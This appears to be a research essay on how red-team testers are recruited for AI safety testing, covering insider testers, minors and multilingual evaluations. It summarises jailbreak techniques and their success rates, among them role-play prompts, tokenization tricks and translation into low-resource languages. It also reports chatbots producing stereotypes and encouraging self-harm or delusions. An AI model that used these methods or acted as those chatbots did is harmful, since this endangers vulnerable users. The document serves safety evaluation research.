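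OpenAI has begun to lengthen the list of scenarios. For Astra, it used attackers such as GPT-Red to write jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and simulated users to test long conversations about mental health and self-harm. A model could also translate scenarios into hundreds of languages. Researchers have examined, in four African languages, whether machine-translated tests reveal the same problems that native speakers find.

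The Astra card also provides slight evidence that progress against an automated attacker can overstate progress against people. The share of indirect injections that OpenAI's models resisted in its GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On 1,810 attacks selected from the Gray Swan arena, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The measures differ, but converting the first to 15 independent attempts still gives a 14-fold improvement. OpenAI had trained Astra against this type of automated attacker, so the larger improvement there is unsurprising. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red.

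### The people who write the tests

Little is known about the people who write scenarios inside companies, but there is some evidence about those who publish red-team datasets, the collections of prompts that many automated tests start from. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although one said that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional.

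This was a convenience sample with its own coverage problems. The researchers searched mainly two websites popular in machine learning, identified 107 suitable people, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. Only 22 accepted, three of them from industry. None of the 22 lacked a computer science background, but even a random sample of that size could plausibly miss such people if they made up as much as 13% of dataset makers. The study also excluded datasets about security exploits, so it offers little evidence about who wrote the scenarios for GPT-Red.

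The interviews are more useful for showing how a writer's background affects a test. One interviewee, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another focused on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. A third, working abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful because the law there differed from the law at home. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees often did not address "risk for whom" and tested for a generic user, without considering groups such as teenagers or older adults.

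Such choices spread because researchers reuse each other's data. Ten of the 22 had worked with existing datasets and usually kept their categories of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022, which has about 38,000 entries written by people. These entries appear to be the crowdworkers' attacks, which contained no computer code and little about self-harm, so a test built only on them would have the same gaps.

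## Testers from the groups that bear the harm

Some dataset makers tested for a generic user. This does harm only if people from the affected groups would have got different results. They might find more failures because they know what to ask, or they might judge the same reply to be worse. A developer needs to know which, because finding more failures calls for different attackers, while a difference in judgment calls only for different raters.

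### Finding failures and judging them

In January 2024, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, each trying to make it break an assigned rule (*STAR*). When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of that group were meant to make half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. Different people then rated whether the model had broken the rule, so the researchers could measure attacking and judging separately.

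Raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders said so in 39% (p = 0.01). (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the insiders' ratings are the right standard, a developer who used only outsiders would have missed about one failure in eight.

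Insiders had no clear advantage as attackers. They got the model to break some rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders, but got it to break the specific rule they had been assigned in only 26%, compared with 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though this doesn't show that the groups were equally effective. The 95% interval for the first difference, calculated from its p-value of 0.10, runs from about 1 percentage point in the outsiders' favour to 13 in the insiders' favour. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made many attacks.

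The design may also have hidden some of the insiders' advantage. Every attacker was given a rule to break and a group to target, so outsiders didn't have to think of either. An insider's knowledge probably helps more in an open-ended exercise, where attackers first have to know that a stereotype exists.

Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that insiders and outsiders tended to object to different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's bigoted remark pass unchallenged, and were more willing to accept that a disclaimer made a reply safe. Averaging the ratings would hide these differences, so when two raters disagreed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, the researchers gave both explanations to a third rater, who was matched to the targeted group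 in the same way.

All the participants lived in the United States and attacked the model in English, so the results provide little evidence about caste in India, for example, or about any group that Americans seldom think about. Even within the US, the study recruited too few non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Only 1% of participants were 65 or over, an even smaller share than in Anthropic's 2022 survey.

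### Twenty people from the wrong universities

South Koreans use the word *jibangdae* for universities outside the Seoul area, and it implies that their students are second-rate. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities through two Korean online communities. After a 20-minute lesson, each spent 45 minutes trying to get a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful output about people like themselves. The researchers offered attack templates with examples about unrelated topics. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the red-teaming, took a break with a guided meditation, and then gave an interview.

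They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The most common approach was to give the chatbot a prejudiced character to play, which worked in 26 of 37 attacks. Many of the details came from the participants' lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play such a parent, interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossiping about the graduate to a friend. The chatbot added its own insults about the graduate's shabby looks and hesitant speech.

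An outsider could have written that prompt, but $p$ in the discovery formula is close to zero for a red-teamer in California who has never heard of *jibangdae*. It is harder to estimate $p$ for a graduate of a Seoul university, because people who hold a prejudice, or hear it from friends, may know its vocabulary very well.

Participants also noticed things in the replies that others might have missed. The harmful behaviour they marked most often, 35 times, was implying that regional universities are inferior. They also frequently marked a chatbot's failure to rebut a biased remark as harmful, a judgement that was more typical of outsiders in STAR. Insiders' judgements may therefore vary with the country and the stigma.

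The study shows that these chatbots would produce such material and that people with no red-teaming experience could get it in under an hour. Because no outsiders took part, it can't show whether insiders do this better than anyone else. One participant said that people who had not experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but testing that claim would have required a comparison group, such as graduates of Seoul universities given the same 45 minutes. The success rate of 63% also mixes the two effects that Weidinger and colleagues separated, because participants scored their own attacks. If Korean insiders rate more severely than outsiders, as American insiders did for hate speech, other raters would have counted fewer than 52 successes.

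### What the work did to them

The clearest results concern the testers' own state of mind. Their distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes. With 20 people, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.6, so distress almost certainly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Testers also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

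Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's insults without contesting them. Several felt that the chatbot's output reflected what society privately thought, because it had learned from so many people's writing. One participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make a chatbot call *jibangdae* students inferior. Others found its refusals comforting.

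Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they could not separate distress caused by attacks on participants' own identity from distress caused by reading offensive text in general. They also did not follow participants over the long term. Nobody reported lasting distress, but if one in ten people suffered it, a group of 20 would include no one affected about 12% of the time.

Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. They described a sense of agency from having moved from relying on chatbots to testing them on behalf of people like themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about distress, because it comes from interviews with the people who had just run the session, and none of the questionnaires measured agency.

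If insiders' main advantage is in judging replies, a developer could have other people write the attacks. Insiders would still have to read the replies, but they would not have to draw on their own humiliations to write prompts. But then nobody would write the tutor's prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good replies as achievements too, so that testers aren't rewarded only for being insulted. They also let testers stop the session on request and still receive the full $38, and had researchers trained in counselling psychology watch for distress. They did not test which of these precautions helped.

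Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. This further precaution was surely right, but it affected coverage, because those seven may have been among the people the stereotype had hurt most. In some groups, the same precaution would exclude nearly everyone.

### Users whom a red team can't simply invite

Lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that chatbots harmed children and other vulnerable people. In January, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for creating chatbot characters, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first suit by a US state over harm from a chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable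 people into suicide, that minors became addicted to it, and that tens of thousands of its users in Florida are under 13.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. All the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

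Even if courts accept every one of these allegations, they can't show how often such harm occurs, because the complaints leave out people who weren't harmed. But to show that a group belongs in the target population, it is enough to show that its members are users, and there is little doubt about that here. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites the institute's own survey, in which 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots. OpenAI offers to notify parents when a teenager may be in danger, so it evidently expects some of its young users to be in crisis.

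The vulnerable group is hard to define. Fortune (2025) reported on seven earlier suits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no previous mental-health problems. If the allegation is true, recruiting testers with a diagnosis would not cover the whole group, because some people at risk would not yet have one.

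Young people can sometimes be recruited as testers. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes young people who, with some teaching, looked for harmful AI behaviour and wrote thoughtful reports on it. Yet research on minors often needs parental consent, which tends to exclude those at highest risk, because children who are afraid of the parent who must sign will seldom be enrolled. Children may also hold back sensitive information when researchers can't promise confidentiality. A panel of teenagers could therefore work well for testing homework help but badly for testing conversations about abuse at home.

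Developers can also reach some people with cognitive disabilities through ordinary recruitment. In STAR, 16% of participants reported a disability affecting cognition, and fewer than half reported no disability, compared with 92% of Anthropic's respondents. STAR's categories included anxiety and depression, which may explain part of the difference. But STAR's participants could follow written instructions with up to five requirements, so they probably did not include anyone who needs help to understand a consent form. Weidinger and colleagues assigned attacks only by race and gender, to avoid overloading the attackers, so they did not compare testers with and without disabilities.

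A red team has to use substitutes for people in crisis and for many minors. For example, nobody should recruit a suicidal person to test whether a chatbot makes their condition worse.

### Clinicians and parents

Professionals who work with vulnerable children are perhaps the best substitute for the children themselves in judging replies. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, interviewed 19 of them in the US, including social workers and therapists. The researchers used records of real harm to children to guide an AI agent in writing messages from imaginary young users, then collected chatbots' replies. They selected 12 of the messages and showed each professional two or three, with two replies to each.

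In one example, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot helped with the gifts but ignored the ages. In another, a user mentioned failing a test and asked where to find high bridges, and a chatbot supplied locations. Some failures were less obvious, such as referring a child to a sexual assault hotline. One professional said that a child who did not see the relationship as violent would never call it.

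The professionals also objected to refusals. A child who has finally asked for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless. Many safety tests count a refusal as a safe reply. This is a form of measurement error, because a developer could improve its score while making its chatbot worse for these children.

Clinicians disagreed about some replies. One thought it could be very dangerous to tell a child to talk to their mother, and another endorsed the advice. The 19 participants each saw two or three scenarios, so an average scenario had only three to five reviewers, too few to tell a real division in the profession from one person's opinion. Clinicians also mainly know the children who reach a clinician. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they have no one else would be missing from a roster of testers, and they may be missing from clinicians' experience too. The professionals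 judged single replies to invented messages, so they could not see harm that builds up over weeks.

Parents know their children's language and habits but have their own interests. Cha and colleagues cite research in which parents and children wanted different things from AI systems, notably on privacy. For example, a parent might count it as a failure when a chatbot keeps a secret that the child wants kept. In some of the scenarios, the parent was part of the danger. Caregivers standing in for adults with severe cognitive disabilities would probably have the same weakness.

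### Adults who remember and adults who pretend

An adult who was bullied or suicidal at 15 could help write and judge tests without a parent's permission. The Korean participants show how useful such memories can be, although many were still living with the stigma. But nearly everyone now over 22 was already an adult when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they can't remember being a lonely teenager with a chatbot to talk to. Relying on adults' memories also leaves out teenagers who did not survive a crisis.

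Testers can instead pretend to be teenagers, or have software do so. Cha and colleagues cite findings that synthetic prompts meant to sound like children often reflect how adults write them. OpenAI's simulated users in long conversations about self-harm could have a similar weakness.

The accounts that testers use can be as unrealistic as their words. The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but only accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects triggered parental alerts. The institute concluded that alerts probably depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager types.

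OpenAI, which is one of Common Sense Media's funders, disputes the results. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it objects that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Whichever explanation is right, a tester with a new account is a poor substitute for a teenager who has used the same account for a year. But a new account is a fair test for a teenager who signs up during a crisis, and if the institute is right, that teenager's parents would not be notified.

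### Records of real conversations

Developers can use what people in trouble actually wrote instead of having testers pretend to be in trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people whose chatbots had reinforced their delusions, including one person who had died by suicide. The chatbots encouraged feelings of grandeur, used affectionate language, and were poorly equipped to respond to suicidal or violent thoughts. Conversations with romantic or friendly themes tended to become extremely long, and a tester with an hour would be unlikely to reproduce them.

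*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts of this kind to test current chatbots. Given 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with those spirals. The users' half of each conversation is real, which no clinician or simulated teenager can offer, but by Kish's measure the histories are worth at most 18 equally active users. People must also usually recognise a delusion before they can report having had one, so those who are still deluded are probably missing. And because the histories are fixed, the test can't show how a user would have responded to a better reply early on.

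Larger collections of conversations suggest that red-team attacks can differ greatly from the problems users ordinarily have. Weidinger and colleagues sorted almost 15,000 conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. Some came from red teams, and others were real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. One cluster, about advice and recommendations, held 30% of the flagged conversations but 1.3% of those from STAR and 0.5% of those from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Users flag useless replies as well as harmful ones, and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting, but style alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

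OpenAI already tests its models partly on difficult requests taken from users and from human red-teamers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra replies to these more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. A developer could also have clinicians score replies to real users' conversations, which would combine the users' own wording with professional judgement. But outside researchers would probably need a parent's permission to read minors' logs, so the sample would again miss teenagers who hide these conversations from their parents.

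## Government exercises across many languages

Several governments have tried to cover the many languages that red teams leave out when they test mainly in English. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK jointly tested two models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. The participating bodies translated a fixed set of prompts and judged the replies, whereas people improvise attacks in most red teaming. They still had to choose the languages, and they did so partly based on who worked for them.

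### Staff as a sampling frame

The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes wanted some languages with plenty of training text and some with little, and they had native speakers of all ten available.

Requiring native speakers is sensible, because without them nobody can tell a bad translation from a bad reply. The requirement also makes the institutes' staff and contacts the sampling frame, so a language that none of them speaks cannot be selected, however many chatbot users speak it.

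Spanish and Hausa are both missing from the list, probably for different reasons. The EU's representatives could surely have found a Spanish speaker, so Spanish was in the sampling frame but the institutes didn't pick it. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but Kenya was the only African participant, so Hausa may never have been in the frame. The same institutes could add Spanish next time, but they might need a new partner to add Hausa.

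The requirement probably also makes the results look better than they would for languages in general. A language enters this frame when a government can afford an AI institute, or when enough speakers have moved to a country that has one. These languages tend to have more digital text than others, and models probably handle them better.

An included language can still have coverage problems. Canada's institute was responsible for Cantonese, which has over 85 million native speakers, about 90% of them in south and southeast China. The institute translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but judged the replies by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer made sense. One was meant to get the model to violate the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

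### How far behind English

The full set contained 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. They tested the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and published the scores only under the names Model A and Model B. An AI judge labelled each reply, and human annotators then checked it. When the two disagreed, the annotators' judgment was final.

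On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Every language stayed within about 10–15% of English. A gap of that size in acceptable replies can mean a large relative difference in unacceptable ones. If 90% of replies were acceptable in English and 78% in another language, unacceptable replies would be more than twice as common in the other language.

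Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, especially outside English. For at least one of the models, only about half of the replies to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. Japanese and Korean have plenty of written text, so the amount of text in a language is at best a rough guide to how well safeguards hold. English did worse than other languages on privacy, about 8% worse than the best language for Model A and 14% worse for Model B. Canada's institute found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often replies were unacceptable, but it tested only privacy and intellectual property, not jailbreaking.

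Several things make these comparisons less reliable. Models produced more gibberish in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and a meaningless reply fails the relevance test but is harmless. Most languages had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run. The AI judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, so it was useful to have native speakers annotate the replies.

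The prompts also came from elsewhere. One, translated into Telugu, asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. Such a prompt tests whether a safeguard works in Telugu, but it can't reveal a harm that only Telugu speakers would think of.

### Invited experts in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, for a contest in November 2024, which it describes in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The experts wrote their own prompts to look for cultural bias in four models, in English and in one language per country. IMDA told them to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers.

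For this event, a partner institute in each country helped find the experts, and IMDA did not issue an open call. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six experts came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association. They know Japanese, but they may not ask a chatbot what a care worker or a retired farmer would ask.

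The experts' local knowledge mattered most before the testing began. IMDA asked them to rank nine categories of bias, and the Indian participants added caste. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. Attackers in the STAR study had little chance to contribute this way because they worked from assigned rules and groups.

In December, IMDA ran an online phase with 308 participants from seven of the countries. A web page, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, describes them as "the online community", although participants needed pre-vetted access to the platform. The two phases allow a rough comparison:

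| | Invited experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Time available | half a day | 12 days |
| Replies flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted by annotators | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted per person | about 25 | about 6 |

On these figures, a wider frame did not make the reports less accurate, because the online participants were as likely as the experts to be right when they flagged a reply. But each online participant found only a quarter as many failures. Effort probably explains much of this difference, since the experts had flown to Singapore to compete and some online participants may have barely taken part.

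IMDA also found that 69.4% of the experts' accepted failures were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. This is weak evidence that safeguards are worse in regional languages, because these shares do not account for how many attempts the experts made in each language. IMDA suspects that the experts' language skills affected the result.

The second contest, in January 2026, did count attempts. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 testers, nominated by institutes in 14 countries, who tried to make simulated apps leak a hidden code. Each tester attacked the same seven apps in English and in a regional language, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. The results depended heavily on the type of attack. Attacks that exploited how a model splits text into small units succeeded 52.5% of the time in regional languages and 21.6% in English. When testers disguised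 the request as a technical task, the rates were nearly equal, at 47.3% and 46.3%. Attacks that relied on politeness or authority succeeded less often in regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%). A strategy that had worked in Vietnamese was less successful when testers tried it on apps in other languages, such as Malay. So results in one omitted language may be a poor guide to results in another.

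Every tester in 2026 had to be proficient in both English and the regional language. This requirement made the comparison possible but excluded people who speak only Khmer or only Lao. These people depend entirely on the safeguards in their own language, and they may phrase things less like a translation from English.

### When everyone is eligible

The nearest thing to an open call came from the US, where NIST ran a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in late 2024. The whole pilot covered seven applications from five organizations, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in the public red-teaming part. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant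 make errors and a television guide reveal spoilers.

The exercise enrolled 457 people, or roughly one in 580,000 American adults. Everyone was eligible, but the sampling frame included only the people the announcement reached. The organizers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, among others, but did not mention languages or ages in the invitation.

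Even people who hear of a call for volunteers differ greatly in how likely they are to answer it. Suppose that 1% of adults are enthusiasts who like breaking software, and that an enthusiast is 100 times as likely to volunteer as anyone else. Enthusiasts will then make up about half the volunteers. If enthusiasts can make the model fail in 30% of sessions and other people in 5%, the average failure rate will be 17.6% among volunteers, compared with 5.3% for the whole population.

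Write $\rho$ for a person's chance of volunteering, $\bar\rho$ for its average and $Y$ for that person's failure rate. The expected error is then approximately

$$\text{volunteers' mean} - \text{true mean} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho, Y)}{\bar\rho}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures whether people who are more likely to volunteer also get more failures. If volunteering is unrelated to failures, the error is zero, even with very few volunteers. Otherwise, a low average response makes the error larger, because the same covariance is divided by a smaller number. The error can also be negative, since someone who struggles with written English may get worse answers from a chatbot and be less likely to sign up to test one.

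After the online exercise, the organizers drew testers for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues describe that team as broad in background, culture and discipline, but give no figures. Choosing by score is a reasonable way to find more failures of the kind that earned points, but for any other purpose it undoes some of the openness of the original call. Open recruitment does not by itself broaden language coverage, as a call to US residents will reach few speakers of Khmer. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, so other organizers may soon face the same choices.

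### What ten languages leave out

Ideally, an estimate of how much the joint test omitted would weight each language by its share of chatbot conversations. Numbers of speakers are a rough substitute. If about 950 million people speak Mandarin as their first language, 390 million English and 550 million one of the other eight, the ten languages are the first languages of somewhat under a quarter of the world's population.

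That overstates the omission among chatbot users, because many people type in a second language, most often English, and users are not spread evenly over the world. A rough guess is that between 30% and 70% of conversations are in untested languages. If replies in those languages were acceptable 10 percentage points less often than replies in the tested ones, the test would overstate overall acceptability by 3 to 7 points.

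The joint test's averages appear to weight each language equally, so Telugu counts as much as Mandarin. This is fine for comparing languages, but it doesn't estimate what a typical user experiences.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages that together have over 1.2 billion speakers. The joint test included only one of them, Telugu, and left out the other 11, which have more than a billion speakers. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official named Ramiah says that models are increasingly deployed in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages. The joint test included none of these except Telugu.

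A roster of 45 languages, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4o, could cover much more of the world's population. About half of all people have one of roughly two dozen languages as their mother tongue, so 45 well-chosen languages would cover a majority. They would still leave out more than 99% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and this omission matters more for finding failures than for estimating an average.

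### Whether the missing languages behave differently

For *IndicSafe*, researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and health, along with harmless questions for comparison. Native speakers translated them into the 12 languages. Ten models produced 60,000 replies, and GPT-4o labelled each as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's replies to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

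This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it requires the same label in all 12 languages. If each translation independently got the usual label with probability 0.84, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time ($0.84^{12}$). Errors by the judge also reduce agreement. A judge that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would give 12 equally safe replies the same label only 28% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so such errors were probably common.

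The labels also create disagreement. If a model refuses a harmful request in Hindi and gives a harmless answer in Odia, both users are safe, but the two replies count as inconsistent. A more useful figure is 63.3%, the share of prompts harmful in English that got a harmful label in a majority of cases across languages. This still leaves considerable inconsistency, but far less than one would infer from 12.8%.

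The differences between languages are more worrying for anyone choosing participants. Models gave more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. India's experts tested in Hindi in both of Singapore's in-person contests. On this evidence, testing in Hindi makes the models look better than they are for many Indians who speak other languages, though Hindi is an obvious choice if a country gets only one language.

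Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tried a much smaller test in September. It put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other languages, out of 375. (The test began with 100 requests, but Gaikwad dropped 25 about copyright, because the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics whether it wanted to or not.)

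Chance is an unlikely explanation. Swahili alone had eight unsafe answers to requests that the model had handled safely in English. If language made no difference, the probability of all eight going that way would be 1 in 256. But a small classifier labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked its labels. If the classifier wrongly flags safe answers more often in Swahili than in English, it could produce the same pattern. Gaikwad argues that the result is a lower bound because the prompts were machine-translated, and properly localised ones would do more damage. That may be so, but labelling errors mean the true figure could also be lower.

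Gaikwad's rate of 9.3% is far below the 79% that an early study of translated jailbreaks reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The two tests used different models and methods, so the difference doesn't measure progress, though later safety training probably contributed to it.

### Translated and adapted prompts

Developers could cover more languages cheaply if translated English prompts were good enough. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers made the first version by correcting a machine translation, and the second by rewriting the first to fit local culture and speech.

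Instead of counting harmful replies, Oppong and colleagues mainly looked inside the models. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. The average list for harmful English prompts differs from the average for safe ones, and earlier research had linked that difference, a direction written $r^{en}$, to refusing. The researchers calculated the corresponding difference for another language, $r^{\ell}$, and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

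$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r^{en} \cdot r^{\ell}}{r^{en} \cdot r^{en}} \times 100\%$$

The result would be 100% if harmful prompts shifted the model in exactly the same way in both languages, and zero if the shifts were unrelated. A negative value means the model moved away from refusing. The figure was below 10% in nearly every combination of language and model, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

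Cultural adaptation made no consistent difference. It weakened the signal for Hausa and Twi, barely changed it for Swahili in Llama, and strengthened it for Amharic in Qwen 2.5. On this evidence, changing the language weakens safeguards more than changing the cultural setting does, and translated prompts are a reasonable first test.

That conclusion depends on an internal signal that may not predict behaviour well. The researchers also estimated that a model would begin with a standard refusal about 1% of the time for both versions. But a model can refuse in many other ways, and these models often repeated themselves or switched languages, so the low figure partly reflects their poor command of the language. Live testing in African languages can also show what native speakers would ask on their own, which rewriting a given prompt cannot.

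### Old and small models

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that are old, small or both.

| Test | Languages besides English | Models | How replies were scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | 9 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | AI judge and human annotators |
| IMDA, 2026 contest | 12 | SEA-LION v4 27B, Gemma 3 27B | whether the app leaked its code |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 | ten, from 2025 or earlier | GPT-4o, with people checking 5% |
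| Gaikwad | 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | small AI classifier |
| Oppong and colleagues | 4 | four with 7–8 billion parameters | mainly internal signals |

The joint test is dated 2026, but its results are probably from before February 2025. According to Resaro, an AI testing company, a Singaporean minister announced a report on testing in ten languages that month.

In *IndicSafe*, the rate of unsafe replies differed greatly with a model's age and size. Two models with 7 billion parameters, from Qwen and Mistral, gave unsafe replies nearly half the time and accounted for half of all unsafe replies. The rate was 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.0% for Grok-3. Grok-3's share of safe replies still varied noticeably by language, but it gave so few unsafe replies that most of this variation must come from refusals and ambiguous answers. For stronger models, the more common problem in these languages may be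 unhelpful replies rather than dangerous ones.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't show that those models fail in Swahili as often as Llama 3.1 8B did. But a low average failure rate can hide a high one in a single language, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 does not list the languages its outside testers used. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the failure rate for each language, along with the number of prompts and whether a native speaker checked the replies.

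## Native speakers of four African languages

In 2023, anyone with Google Translate could get past GPT-4's safeguards most of the time. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it complied with 79% of them in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani).

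The 79% is the chance that someone who tries a request in all four languages succeeds at least once. The success rate was 53% for isiZulu alone and 16% for Guarani alone. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate was close to that, so a request that failed in one language still had nearly its usual chance of succeeding in the next.

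Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to about 10% of them in low-resource languages and under 4% in high-resource ones. Much of the gap between these rates and the 79% comes from the choice of languages and the way of counting. When both teams tested GPT-4 in Bengali, with different prompts, they found unsafe reply rates of 13.3% and 12.7%.

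Yong and colleagues had relied on machine translation, and they asked for tests with human translations or with what native speakers would naturally type.

### Single messages

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, came closer to such a test in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*. They tested Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Swahili on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven were more than a year old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

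They began with single messages, using 47 of Deng and colleagues' prompts that had been machine-translated well. These mostly failed to elicit harmful replies. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

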